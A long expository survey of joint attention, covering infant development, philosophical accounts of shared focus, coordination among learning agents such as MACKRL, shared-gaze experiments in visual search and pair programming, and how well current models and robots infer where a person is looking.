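# Joint attention as a coordination mechanism for artificial agents and their human partners

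## What joint attention is, in people and in machines

Joint attention occurs when two parties attend to the same thing and each is aware that they share the focus. A mother and her one-year-old do this when they both watch a dog go by, look at each other and smile. Developmental psychologists have studied joint attention since the 1970s because children seem to learn words, and much of what they know about other minds, in moments like this. Philosophers and roboticists took up the subject later, the roboticists because a machine that can share a focus with a person or another machine might be easier to work with. Researchers still disagree about how much awareness joint attention requires, and many machines whose builders say they have it do something simpler.

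### From looking to looking together

Ruth and Omar are cooking in the same kitchen when a pan of milk comes to the boil. Ruth, at the sink, and Omar, in the doorway, both see the milk rising, but neither has noticed the other. This is parallel attention, in which two watchers attend to the same target without being aware that they share it. It is easy to produce. *The challenges of joint attention* (Kaplan and Hafner, 2006) describes two robots that both turn towards a squeaking toy, and two that both fix on the single pink ball in a box of blue ones. Their heads point the same way only because each robot responds to the squeak or the colour.

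Now suppose Omar is looking at Ruth instead. He sees her staring at the stove and turns to find out why. Turning one's attention to where someone else is looking is called gaze following. Omar now knows that they are both watching the milk, but Ruth doesn't know this. Kaplan and Hafner point out that a robot could learn gaze following by trial and error, because looking where others look often turns up something interesting.

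Even if Ruth knows what Omar knows, that may not be enough for them to coordinate. Suppose each sees the other reflected in the dark window and believes the other hasn't noticed. Both know that both are watching the milk, but Ruth thinks Omar is unaware of her, so she has no reason to expect him to leave the pan to her. On a loose reading of "aware that they share the focus", this already counts as joint attention, and much of the philosophical argument is about why it shouldn't. Ruth and Omar settle who will take the pan when their eyes meet, he tips his head at the stove, and she nods. She can then take it, and he can get out of her way.

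Kaplan and Hafner also require both agents to attend to the same aspect of the object. Two robots may look at the same toy rabbit, each informed that the other is looking, while one means to play with it and the other is merely drawn to its colour. Kaplan and Hafner don't count this as joint attention. Similarly, if Ruth is worried about the milk and Omar is admiring the pan, they don't have joint attention in this sense, even if they nod to each other.

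Researchers often measure something much looser than any of this. *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads* tabulates the definitions in use. Many studies count any moment when both partners attend to the same object, even without eye contact. A few count eye contact without an object, and others require a glance from object to partner or from partner to object. The same study found that untrained observers could not reliably identify the "sharing looks" that are supposed to mark true joint attention. Figures for "time in joint attention" may therefore not be comparable between laboratories, and a robot with a camera faces at least the same difficulty as those observers.

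### How infants get there

Scaife and Bruner (1975), in *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant*, studied how well babies follow a change in an adult's gaze. They were interested because a mother can single out far more of the surroundings for a baby who responds to such signals than for one who ignores them. Most of the eight- to ten-month-olds and all of the 11- to 14-month-olds followed the adult's line of sight. Although the title refers to joint attention, the results show only gaze following and leave open whether the babies knew that they and the adult were looking at the same thing.

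Tang et al. (2023) controlled for infants' motivation and attentiveness, and for how often they would look at the target by chance. They found no reliable gaze following until after six months, then a slow rise between seven and twelve months. In Kaplan and Hafner's survey of older experiments, a baby at six months turns to the correct side of the room but may be off by as much as 60 degrees. At nine months it follows the line of sight accurately but stops at the first object on it, right or wrong. By twelve months it finds the correct object, and by eighteen it turns to look for things outside its own field of view.

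Pointing develops in a similar way. Babies of about nine months point at things they want, even when nobody else is in the room. At around twelve months they begin to point things out to people, including things nobody could hand them, such as an aeroplane.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello interprets the change at around the first birthday as a change in understanding. In his account, younger infants follow and direct other people's attention without seeing those people as agents with intentions. After the change, infants do see them as agents with intentions and can begin to share intentions with them. Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter set a demanding standard for joint attention: the partners "must know together that they are attending to the same thing". Perapoch Amadó (2025), in *Who Leads and Who Follows*, contrasts this with the older, looser definition, "looking where someone else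 is looking".

The evidence for a shift is that several skills appear at almost the same time, including imitation, communicative gesture, and checking an adult's face before reacting to something new. This is suggestive, but György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. They hold that one-year-olds can treat an action as aimed at an outcome without attributing any state of mind to the actor. It is harder to explain in this way why eighteen-month-olds who watch an adult try and fail to do something will copy what the adult was trying to do.

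### Degrees of jointness

Some of the disagreement may come from using one term for several things. *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge* (Siposova and Carpenter, 2019) proposes that researchers have used "joint attention" for a cluster of different skills, and sorts these into four levels.

The lowest level is monitoring attention, in which Omar watches Ruth watch the milk and only he knows what he learns. The next is common attention. The milk hisses loudly onto the hob while both cooks are a step away and trying to get dinner ready. Each can assume, without looking, that the other has noticed and knows that they have noticed too. But each makes that judgement separately and could be wrong, for example if Omar has earphones in. In mutual attention, they make eye contact over the pan. Each now takes part in the other's experience instead of observing it from outside, a difference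 Siposova and Carpenter describe as second-personal versus third-personal. Shared attention adds deliberate communication, in this case the tip of the head and the nod.

The two upper levels meet the definition of joint attention outright. Common attention meets it only when both guesses happen to be right, which makes it unreliable for two machines.

Some experimental evidence indicates that the last step matters. Siposova's *Attending and knowing together* reports two studies in which children aged five to seven played a game where they could cooperate with a partner or play safe alone. While they decided, the partner either made communicative eye contact or looked at them without communicating. The communicative look led children to expect cooperation, and in the second study they protested when the partner then failed to cooperate, having taken the look as something close to a promise.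 The setting helped because cooperation was already an option in the game, so the partner could use a look to promise something definite.

### What makes the focus shared

The philosophical dispute starts from cases like the dark window. In Peacocke's version (2002, *Joint Attention*), two people face each other through a pane of glass that each wrongly takes for a one-way mirror. Both attend to an animal off to one side, and each sees the other attending to it but thinks himself unseen. Peacocke says this case lacks openness, because in real joint attention nothing is hidden. Openness is hard to define without a metaphor. Peacocke's essay and a rival one by John Campbell appeared in a 2005 collection edited by Naomi Eilan and colleagues, and the debate has mostly followed their two positions since.

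An older answer appeals to common knowledge, which is something all parties know, know that the others know, and so on without end. In philosophy, the idea comes mainly from David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer. On this view, Ruth and Omar jointly attend to the milk when they have common knowledge that each is attending to it. The obvious objection is that no one can keep endless levels of "she knows that he knows" in mind.

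The complaint is weaker than it looks, because a small stock of facts can generate all the levels. Schiffer's own example is a candle on a dinner table, but the milk will do:

1. Ruth knows that the milk is rising.
2. She knows that people with working eyes see what is in front of them, and she sees Omar facing the pan. So she knows that he knows.
3. Omar knows the same rule about people, and Ruth has seen that he can see her facing the pan. So she knows that he knows that she knows.

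The same materials support reasoning to any level, though nobody has to carry it out. Battich and Geurts (2020), in *Joint attention and perceptual experience*, remind critics that Lewis described the levels as a "chain of implications, not steps in anyone's actual reasoning". They don't defend the knowledge view, but they offer another consideration in its favour. If one person points at a tree, the other sees the same tree whether the first means to show the apples, the smooth trunk or the fungus on the bark. Background knowledge, such as knowing that they came out to pick apples, is needed to settle which of these the two are attending to.

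Peacocke objects that two six-year-olds can share attention to a candle without any theory of what normal people see. He argues that people form this theory by generalising from episodes in which it was already plain that someone else saw what they saw. If so, common knowledge is built on joint attention.

On Peacocke's account, two people jointly attend to an object when (a) both attend to it; (b) each is aware that the other can perceive this attention, any perception of it, any perception of that, and so on with no fixed limit; and (c) each is aware that this whole state of awareness, (a) to (c), exists. Because the third clause refers to itself, perceivers don't have to go through endless levels of perceiving.

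Peacocke uses an encyclopedia to explain how one finite state can yield endless levels of awareness. Suppose the encyclopedia contains the sentence "Rome is Italy's capital and this encyclopedia contains this conjunction" (call it C), and suppose an encyclopedia is committed to whatever follows from its commitments. It is committed to C. But C implies that the encyclopedia contains C, and so that it is committed to C. It is therefore committed to being committed to C, and the step repeats forever, so one finite sentence yields every level of commitment. Peacocke concedes that people don't automatically become aware of everything their awareness implies, but someone in the self-referring state has what they need to reach any particular level when necessary.

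Campbell thinks all of this is too complicated. He treats joint attention as a basic three-place relation between two perceivers and an object, one that is part of what the experience is like: "The other person is there, as co-attender, in the periphery of your experience." The view requires no layered beliefs or theory of normal eyesight, so it can apply to a one-year-old. It also promises to explain how two people can safely commit to a risky joint action, such as attacking a target together, when any finite chain of "he knows that she knows" would leave some doubt.

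The problem is the word "co-attender". If it means only someone who attends to the same object, Peacocke replies, then the people on either side of the glass qualify. If it means someone jointly attending in the full sense, the account is circular. Battich and Geurts take this second objection further. If Ruth perceives the milk as co-attended by Omar, and co-attention just is joint attention, then she perceives it as perceived by Omar as co-attended by her, and the endless levels return. Calling the relation basic doesn't prevent this, since "and" is a basic term in most systems of logic and endless strings of conclusions still follow from a single "p and q". Campbell could borrow Lewis's reply that these levels are implications, which nobody has to work through, but he would then lose his main complaint against the knowledge view.

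A third group holds that communication is what makes attention joint. Laing (2026), in *Is joint attention an essentially communicative relation?*, sets two tests for any account. It must explain how true joint attention differs from two people covertly tracking each other's attention, and it must not require too much of a baby of nine to twelve months. This group thinks Campbell's account fails the first test and Peacocke's fails the second. Carpenter and Kristin Liebal propose that partners exchange looks that work like small remarks ("Isn't that great?"). Laing objects that if these looks are remarks in the full sense, the infant must recognise that the adult intends the infant to recognise the adult's intention, which is almost as demanding as the account it replaces. In his own, less demanding version, the partners interact through perception, using their ability to catch and direct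 each other's attention.

Laing's version is probably the easiest for someone building a machine to work with, because an observer can see whether a robot catches and directs attention. Under the knowledge view, the machine needs a model of its partner's beliefs and a rule for extending it. Campbell's view is mostly out of reach because it concerns conscious experience, but his requirement that each partner's continued attention be among the causes of the other's is testable. An engineer can interrupt one partner's attention and see whether the other's changes.

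### Four skills a machine would need

Kaplan and Hafner agree with Tomasello. They define joint attention as a collaborative coupling between agents with intentions, in which each agent aims to attend to the same aspect of the environment. They derive four skills from this definition.

The first is detecting attention. A kitchen robot would have to work out from Ruth's head and eyes that she is looking at the stove. The second is directing attention by pointing, speaking or looking in a way she will notice. The third is social coordination, which includes taking turns, swapping roles and keeping up a back-and-forth. The fourth is treating others as intentional. The robot must interpret Ruth's reach for a cloth as part of a plan to move a hot pan, and allow that her plans may differ from its own.

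An agent can have one of these skills without another. It may influence another agent without perceiving the effect, or perceive another's behaviour without being able to interpret it. For the same reason, following, initiating and checking attention are separate behaviours in a robot. Having intentions is easy by Kaplan and Hafner's definition. An intentional action needs a starting state, a goal, a plan and some monitoring of progress, and they accept that many simple self-regulating devices would qualify. Attributing intentions to others is harder. When they surveyed the field in 2006, they found that most robots managed simultaneous looking or simple coordinated behaviour, and that nobody had combined all four skills.

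### The vocabulary of learning agents

Much of the later work uses agents that learn their behaviour. An agent here is any program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A reward is a number the agent receives according to how things turn out. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total reward.

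Two such agents could be trained in the kitchen, one to the left of the stove and one to the right, with a reward of 1 whenever exactly one of them lifts the pan. They get 0 if both reach for it and collide, or if neither does and the milk boils over. After enough practice they will probably settle on a rule such as "the left one lifts". This is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only because both partners made it. "The right one lifts" would work just as well, and a second pair, trained separately, may well settle on that instead.

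In self-play, agents train with each other or with copies of themselves. Their self-play score is their result when tested with the partners they trained with, and here both pairs score 1. The cross-play score is the result when agents from separate training runs are paired. If the left robot from the first pair works with the right robot from the second, both reach for the pan. If the other two work together, neither does. The cross-play score is therefore 0, even though each robot scored 1 with its training partner. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together, and a high self-play score is not evidence that agents can do it.

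### Attention maps

Neural networks have something that engineers call attention, and the word invites confusion. A network that processes a camera image may divide it into patches and compute a score for each. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, usually by the formula wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is the score of patch i. A patch whose score is 2.5 higher than another's gets about twelve times its weight. The network multiplies the features of each patch by its weight and adds up the results, so that heavily weighted patches contribute more to what comes next. The set of weights is an attention map. For the robot on the left of the stove it might look like this:

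| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | window 0.02 | shelf 0.03 | clock 0.05 |
| **Middle** | kettle 0.05 | milk pan 0.60 | other robot 0.10 |
| **Bottom** | drawer 0.05 | cloth 0.05 | floor 0.05 |

The network takes in all nine patches at once, in different proportions, whereas a person who looks at the milk points both eyes at it and sees little of the clock. A heavy weight on the milk is therefore not the same as looking at it. A large network also computes many such maps in parallel, and these can differ. Even a heavily weighted patch may have little influence, because later stages of the network may make little use of what it contributed.

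The most important difference for coordination is that people show where their attention is without meaning to. Omar can see where Ruth is looking and act on it. The robot's weights in the table are numbers inside a program. When the 0.60 moves from the pan to the kettle, the camera may still be pointing straight ahead, and nothing on the robot's outside changes.

Suppose the robot on the right computes a map that also puts 0.60 on the pan. The matching maps are a case of parallel attention, like Ruth at the sink and Omar in the doorway, because neither network has any input that depends on the other's attention weights. If an engineer shifted the second robot's map to the window without changing its visible behaviour, the first robot would carry on exactly as before. A designer can reward agents for producing matching maps during training, but the result is still parallel attention unless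 each agent has some access to the other's focus when they act.

Sending each robot the other's map supplies that access and puts them in the same position as in the pane-of-glass case. Each robot now has information about what the other is attending to, but not about whether its own map has arrived.

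## Which coordination problems a shared focus can solve

Seeing each other's attention maps could help two robots with some jobs but not others. A shared focus is most useful when partners must settle on one thing and have no other way to choose it. When one partner only needs to guess what the other will do next, gaze following is often enough. If the work goes faster when they split up, attending to the same thing can slow them down.

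### Agreeing, predicting and dividing

Suppose Ruth and Omar are carrying a table out of the kitchen through one of two doors. They have to head for the same door, and neither is better, so they can't decide by comparing them. A glance at one door can settle the choice if both of them notice it. They wouldn't need the glance if they always used the left door, or if one door were already open, since each could expect the other to prefer it.

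Predicting a partner's next move usually doesn't require joint attention. Omar sees Ruth look from the oven to the worktop, guesses that she is about to put something hot there, and clears a space. Ruth doesn't have to know that he saw her. Speakers also tend to look at an object just before they mention it, so a listener who follows their gaze can often identify the object before hearing its name. Joint attention helps when each partner's plan depends on the other's. Ruth will carry a hot dish straight to the worktop only if she knows that Omar has noticed and will make room.

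If two partners have lost a pan lid, they should search different cupboards. Each still benefits from knowing where the other is looking, but uses this to look somewhere else. This isn't joint attention, though it relies on the same ability to read a partner's attention.

A designer can sort most tasks by asking two questions. First, would either partner make worse choices if neither could see the other's focus? If not, sharing focus is unnecessary. Second, would directing both partners to the same thing improve the result or harm it? The answers may change during the task. *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (Golrang and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research on pair programming, where two people work on one program together. That research separates phases in which the partners work through the same code from phases in which each reads alone.

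### Two strangers and five cards

Two strangers sit in front of five identical cards and win if they pick the same one. They can't talk and haven't agreed on anything beforehand. Whatever card one picks, the other has a one in five chance of picking it too.

If each can now see which card the other is looking at, the obvious policy is to follow the other's gaze, but this fails when they start on different cards and both follow at once. If one is looking at card 2 and the other at card 4, they swap cards, then swap back, and continue forever, even though each reads the other's gaze perfectly. People who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side have much the same problem.

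The two strangers can reach agreement by tossing coins. At each exchange, each stranger keeps the present card with probability one half and otherwise switches to the card the other was looking at. They still disagree if both keep or both switch, but they match if exactly one switches, which happens half the time. Once they match, keeping and switching lead to the same card, so they stay matched. With five cards, they start out mismatched with probability 0.8, and each exchange halves that probability, so their chance of agreeing after n exchanges is 1 − 0.8/2ⁿ. This gives 60% after one exchange, 90% after three, and about 98.8% after six. The number of cards has little effect on the result after six exchanges. With a hundred cards, they would start at 1% and still reach about 98.5%.

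If both keep their card with probability p, each exchange settles a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the mismatches, which is greatest when p is one half, as in the coin policy. They could finish in a single exchange if one always kept and the other always followed, but they would first have to agree on who leads, which is the same sort of problem. The coin policy settles half of the mismatches per exchange however often the partner keeps their card, which makes it attractive for zero-shot coordination. Researchers have since trained agents on a card game of this kind.

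The calculation assumes that the strangers have time for six exchanges and never misread each other. A partner whose eyes wander for no reason can also break a match the pair has already reached.

### Common knowledge from what each can see

The strangers need those exchanges because they start with no common knowledge to reason from. Agents that already have it can skip the exchanges. If the kitchen robots have common knowledge that the pan's handle points left, each can apply the rule "whoever is nearer the handle lifts" and reach the same answer.

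Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (MACKRL), obtain common knowledge from overlapping fields of view. They assume that each agent sees everything within its field of view accurately and nothing outside it, and that all the agents know how far each one can see. In their example, agents A and B can see each other, so their positions are common knowledge between them. Agent C sees both from further away, but they can't see C. C also knows where A and B are, but has no common knowledge with either, because neither knows what C can see.

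They prove that if every agent in a group can see every other, the group's common knowledge consists of whatever all of them can see. If even one agent can't see another, the group has no common knowledge. The reasoning starts with a list of what each agent sees. In each round, every agent crosses off anything it can't confirm is on everyone else's list, and confirming this requires seeing the other agents. When they can all see each other, their lists are the same after one round and further rounds remove nothing, so every level of "A knows that B knows" holds. If C can see A but A can't see C, A's list is empty after the first round, and C's is empty after the second because nothing is left on A's list.

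The people on either side of Peacocke's pane of glass would fail this test, since each is wrong about what the other can see. The assumption is more reasonable for robots with known cameras. But the rule covers what agents can see, whether or not they are attending to it. Two agents can therefore have common knowledge of an object that neither is using, which gives them the openness Peacocke asked for without the shared focus.

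Each agent usually knows more than the group has in common, and a team that acted only on common knowledge would waste the rest. MACKRL deals with this by making decisions at three levels:

1. A pair selector sorts the agents into pairs, using only what the whole team has in common. For A, B and C this is nothing, so the selector can only apply a fixed preference that it learned in training, such as A with B and C alone.
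2. A pair controller looks at what A and B have in common. It either chooses an action for each of them or leaves the choice to them individually.
3. If the pair controller leaves the choice to them, each agent picks its own action from everything it has observed.

Every agent runs these steps for itself. A and B give the pair controller the same input and get the same result, so each can carry out its half of the plan without sending a message. The agents learn all three levels together, using a network that receives the full state of the game only during training. The main drawback is the number of possible pairings, which reaches 10,395 for eleven agents. Restricting the selector to a random subset of them slowed learning only modestly.

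The cleanest test was a small game in which a coin toss decided which of two payoff tables applied. In some rounds the agents had common knowledge of the table. In the others, each agent separately either saw it or didn't. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues kept each agent's chance of seeing the table at 75% and varied only how much of this knowledge was common. Independent learners scored the same throughout. MACKRL agents scored no better than independent learners when none of the knowledge was common, but did better when some of it was. When all of it was common, they matched a central controller that saw both agents' observations. Since each agent's chance of seeing the table never changed, the improvement came from the knowledge being common.

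"Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning" also tests MACKRL on three battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls a unit with a limited circular view. MACKRL learned faster and reached a higher final win rate than a closely related method that doesn't use common knowledge. It also learned faster than QMIX, the best method at the time, but their final win rates were about the same. The trained pair controllers tended to choose actions for both units when the two could see many of the same enemies, and to leave the choice to the individual units when they had few enemies in common view.

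Noisy sensors break the guarantee. A might detect B at the edge of its view while B fails to detect A, so A thinks they have common knowledge and B doesn't. Each agent then works out its own version of the pair's policy, and their actions may not fit together. Suppose the left kitchen robot gives the plan "left lifts" a probability of 0.6 and the right one gives it 0.5, with "right lifts" as the alternative. If they draw their plans separately, they choose different plans half the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both agents the same random number between 0 and 1. Each robot chooses "left lifts" if the number is below its own probability, so they disagree only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10% of the time. In the payoff-table game, scores fell gradually as the researchers corrupted more of the agents' information about what was common knowledge.

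In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), as in the stag hunt, a risky joint action benefits the players only if both take part. One player learns that conditions are good, and the players' computers then send confirmations back and forth until one gets lost. However many get through, players who reason strictly in their own interest never take the risk, because the other might have received one message fewer, and whoever acts alone bears the loss. Agents that share a single reward can do better, because they can learn to act as soon as one message arrives and accept an occasional failure.

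### Searching together by looking apart

Brennan, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Coordinating cognition*, asked people to find an O among Qs on a screen, either alone or with a partner in another place. Some pairs could talk, others saw a cursor showing where their partner was looking, and others had both. Pairs with only the gaze cursor did best and took half as long as people searching alone. They did better than pairs who had both, which suggests that talking hindered the search more than it helped.

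Two people will usually find something sooner than one even if they ignore each other, because the trial ends when either finds it. Brennan and colleagues allowed for this by pairing people who had searched alone and taking the faster time on each trial. The real pairs with shared gaze were still faster. They had divided the screen, with each partner mostly keeping to one side.

Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with and against each other*, repeated the comparison with 17 pairs. The target was an upright striped patch among 24 slightly tilted ones, and a red outline marked the patch the partner was looking at. The median search took 5.80 seconds alone and 2.84 seconds together, with errors on 2% of trials in both cases. Simulated pairs, built from the solo trials, took 0.943 seconds longer than the real ones. So about two of the three seconds saved came from having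 a second searcher, and about one came from seeing where that person was looking. The real partners also looked less often at patches the other had already checked. Some of the gain may come from practice, though, since everyone did the solo trials first and the simulated pairs were built from them.

Pairs whose gaze overlapped more tended to rate their collaboration higher, so people's sense of working well together may be a poor guide to whether they are dividing a search efficiently.

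In a very similar experiment, pairs with shared gaze were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as a single searcher. The benefit disappeared or reversed in some studies where both partners had to find the target before the trial could end. Wahn and Schmitz (2022), in *Labor division in collaborative visual search*, attribute this to each searcher having to keep checking whether the other had stopped, which left less attention for the search. But once one of them had found the target, the cursor helped the other find it.

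Searching for something together can be seen as two coordination problems, first dividing the search and then agreeing on what was found. In *Coordinating spatial referencing using shared gaze*, Neider and colleagues had pairs look for a sniper in the windows of a city scene and agree on the location. Pairs did this faster with cursors showing where their partner was looking than by speaking. In *Gazed and Confused*, D'Angelo and Gergle found that seeing a partner's gaze made remote pairs more accurate when they referred to objects that are hard to describe. Wahn and others separated the two stages in a 2015 experiment that compared the cursor with tones whose apparent position matched the partner's gaze. Pairs searched faster with the tones, which left their eyes free, but agreed faster with the cursor, which was more precise.

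People also divide the work less well than they could. Wahn and Schmitz report that most pairs split the screen evenly, even when one partner is much faster. A partner who searches twice as fast should take two thirds of the screen. Teams of three outperform pairs, but by less than the extra person should allow, partly because their searches overlap more.

### Learning and programming in pairs

Programming partners often need to look at the same lines, and pairs who do so tend to work better together. Patrick Jermann and Marc-Antoine Nüssli tracked the eyes of forty pairs of engineering students as they worked out what programs did. According to the abstract in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Looking at the Same Thing in Pair Programming Tasks* (2012), closely coupled gaze was typical of pairs who made an effort to build a shared understanding. This is a correlation, and although looking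 at the same code may help partners understand each other, mutual understanding is also likely to lead them to look at the same code.

The first of Golrang and Sharma's three studies has the same limitation. Among 36 pairs fixing bugs, the more successful half had more similar gaze. But the researchers compared where partners looked over 30-second periods, so parallel attention would score as well as joint attention. They also estimated mental effort from the partners' pupils. In every more successful pair, similarity in effort helped predict later similarity in gaze. Partners may therefore look at the same things partly because they are thinking together, though the order of events doesn't prove this.

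In *Improving Communication Between Pair Programmers Using Shared Gaze Awareness* (D'Angelo and Begel, 2017), twelve pairs of professional developers tidied up the code of a simple game, with and without a coloured bar in the margin that marked the five lines around the partner's gaze. The bar turned from yellow to green when both were looking at the same place, so each could see that the focus was shared. Partners looked at the same code 11.9% of the time with the bar, compared with 5.9% without it. Words like "this" and "here" made up 46% of their references to the code, compared with 18% without the bar, and partners acknowledged references in 1.7 seconds instead of 2.1.

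The acknowledgement figures are less impressive than they look because, when a partner said nothing, D'Angelo and Begel counted the next moment of overlapping gaze within ten seconds as an acknowledgement. The bar doubled the amount of overlap, so it would have increased this count even if nobody understood any better. The bar did not affect completion time, because every pair used the full 15 minutes allowed. The experiment shows that the bar changed where people looked and how they talked, but not that it helped them write code better or faster.

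Golrang and Sharma cite some direct evidence on learning from a 2013 experiment by Schneider and colleagues, in which students who could see their partner's gaze collaborated better and learned more than students who couldn't.

In their second study, Golrang and Sharma compared four groups of 30 pairs. The first group had no help. The second saw a gaze bar and a prompt to talk when shared attention dropped. The third received hints about the bug when the partners' mental effort diverged, and the fourth received both kinds of help. The attention group fixed more bugs than the group without help but fewer than the group with hints, and the combined group fixed the most. Since the attention group also got the prompt to talk, its gain may not be due to the gaze bar. Hints about a bug would help people fix it wherever they were looking. A third study, with 26 pairs, found a benefit from stepping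 in before a predicted lapse, but that system could also offer AI code completion.

The attention group also spent a larger share of its time than the other three groups in a state where partners' gaze matched closely but their mental effort did not. The bar and the prompt had aligned the partners' gaze more reliably than their thinking.

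## Working out what a partner is attending to

The searchers and programmers in these experiments knew where their partner was looking because an eye tracker recorded it and a computer drew it on the screen. A robot in Ruth and Omar's kitchen usually has no such help, so it has to infer what Ruth is attending to from her eyes and head, or from what she does. If the partner is another program and has no eyes, its behaviour is the only evidence.

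### From camera image to object

Suppose the robot's camera shows Ruth sitting at the table. Getting from that picture to the thing she is looking at usually takes four steps:

1. Find her head and draw a box around it. If she has turned away, the face detector may fail, and then the later steps have nothing to work on.
2. Estimate which way she is looking, from the angle of her head and, if the picture is sharp enough, from her eyes.
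3. Combine this direction with the layout of the room. In a flat picture, the line from Ruth's eyes may cross both a cup in front of her and a shelf far behind it, so the robot needs some idea of how far away each thing is.
4. Choose an object. The simplest rule is to extend the line until it hits something. Other methods give each object a probability, based partly on the line and partly on how likely the object is to draw anyone's attention.

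Many recent systems use one neural network for the last three steps. The network takes in the whole picture and the position of the head, and produces a heat map of where the person is probably looking. The system uses the peak of the map as its estimate.

Neuber, Culemann and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes ahead*, reviewed humanoid robots that can follow a person's gaze to an object. They call this ability gaze following because they think joint attention requires an understanding of other people's goals and beliefs that robots don't yet have. They started with 3,355 records and kept 29 studies, though their abstract gives 28. They left out factory arms, surgical robots and robots remotely controlled by a hidden person.

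In 14 of the 29 studies, the researchers made the objects easy to find. Seven studies kept them in fixed places, such as the left and right of a table, so the robot only had to tell which way the person had turned. Four attached visual markers to them, and three relied on bright, distinctive colours. These arrangements are reliable in a laboratory but not much use in a kitchen, where people move things around. The accuracies in the review range from 59% to 100%, but the tasks differed and 12 studies list only one participant, so it is hard to say how well these robots would do with strangers.

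Most of the robots used head direction as a substitute for gaze, which misses any glance made with the eyes alone. One study compared the two methods with ten participants and an iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Using cameras in both cases, the robot identified the right object 60.6% of the time from head direction and 81.5% from the eyes. According to Neuber and colleagues, tracking the eyes from a distance requires a high-resolution camera with a narrow field of view and a fast network connection, which may explain why few robots do it.

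Eye-tracking glasses make the second step much more accurate. They shine infrared light at the eye and calculate gaze direction from the reflection off the cornea. They also work when Ruth has her back to the robot, unlike methods that need a camera view of her face. Four of the studies used head-mounted trackers, which took 30 to 120 readings a second.

The glasses have drawbacks too. Ruth has to put them on, and they generally need calibrating to her eyes. Kosmydel, Gajewski and Białek (2026), in *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings*, avoided them in their work with infants because wearing a tracker makes the situation less natural. The glasses also give Ruth's gaze relative to her own head, so the robot still has to work out which object in its own view lies in that direction.

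### How accurate current models are

To read gaze from images, a robot's designer can now use either a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, or a specialised model trained on gaze. Some specialised models are vision-language models that researchers have adapted.

Several recent papers test how well models can tell where a person is looking. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) identified the person to the model in words, such as "the man in a black suit", while *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) supplied a box around the person's head. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a specialised model and compared it with 33 general ones.

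Many of the pictures come from GazeFollow, a collection of about 122,000 photographs. About ten annotators marked where each person in its test set seemed to be looking. Researchers usually report the distance error, which is how far the model's point falls from the annotated one when the picture is scaled to a square with sides of length 1. A purely sideways error of 0.1 is a tenth of the picture's width.

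| Test | Best general model tested | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' *VL4Gaze*, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.143 | Qwen3-VL-8B after gaze training, 0.063 |
| Wang and colleagues' *Eyes on VLM*, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.131 | MTGS, 0.096 |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 0.131 | LookAnything, 0.094 |

The specialised model does best in every row, but results are not comparable across rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.131 in the second test and 0.194 in the third, which used different pictures and described the person in words. Results also depend on the prompt. In *Eyes on VLM*, the error of the unadapted Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.332 to 0.215 when the prompt included two worked examples and told the model to reason step by step.

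General models may also rely heavily on guessing from the scene. In *VL4Gaze*, GPT-5 was the best commercial model at naming what a person was looking at, but it picked the correct gaze direction out of eight only 44% of the time. Someone holding a phone is probably looking at it, so a model can name the phone without examining the person's eyes. Such guesses will fail when Ruth looks at something unexpected, which is when a robot most needs to identify what she is looking at.

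*OmniGF* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how a general model can become a good specialised one. The original model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had a distance error of 0.340 on GazeFollow. Training it to write better coordinates as text reduced the error to 0.114. Adding a component that draws a heat map reduced it to 0.104, and supplying a close-up of each person's head reduced it to 0.091. Much of the original model's error therefore came from a lack of training on the task, and some of the rest came from having to express a position as text.

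A single human annotator has an average error of 0.096 on GazeFollow, so OmniGF is slightly better than a person on this measure. The comparison favors the model because Miao and colleagues measure the distance to the average of the annotators' points, and a model that learns what a typical annotator would say can land nearer that average than any one annotator does. The annotators were also judging from a photograph, and nobody had tracked the eyes of the person in it. OmniGF does worse than a person on VideoAttentionTarget, a set of clips from television shows, where its error is 0.096 and the human error is 0.051.

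A robot that has to fetch something needs to identify the right object more than the exact point where a person is looking. GazeHOI is a set of pictures of people looking at objects they are using, and its main measure is how often a model's predicted gaze point falls inside the box around the correct object. OmniGF scores 78.6% and LookAnything 77.1%. The best models therefore miss the object in more than one picture in five, even though the person's hands often show which object it is.

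There is some evidence that specialised models can cope with new surroundings. Tang and colleagues tested LookAnything on indoor scenes and operating theatres from two collections it hadn't trained on, and its error was lower than that of three earlier specialised models on both. They also demonstrated it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, which watched three people in shopping scenes, but they report no scores for this.

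Other tests measure whether a model can tell that two people are sharing attention. *Eyes on VLM* scores models by F1, which combines the proportion of "yes" answers that are correct with the proportion of true cases that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. Half the test cases were positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.667. Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.726) and ChatGPT-5.4 (0.717) did only a little better than that, and the unadapted Qwen3-VL-8B did worse, at 0.628. The specialised MTGS scored 0.817.

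Kosmydel and colleagues trained a model on recordings of 13 pairs of infants and caregivers, with one camera facing each partner. On frames from two held-out recordings, it detected joint attention with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for Llama 4, a general model, and about 50% for guessing. Their model processed about nine pairs of frames a second, while Llama 4 took about seven seconds per pair.

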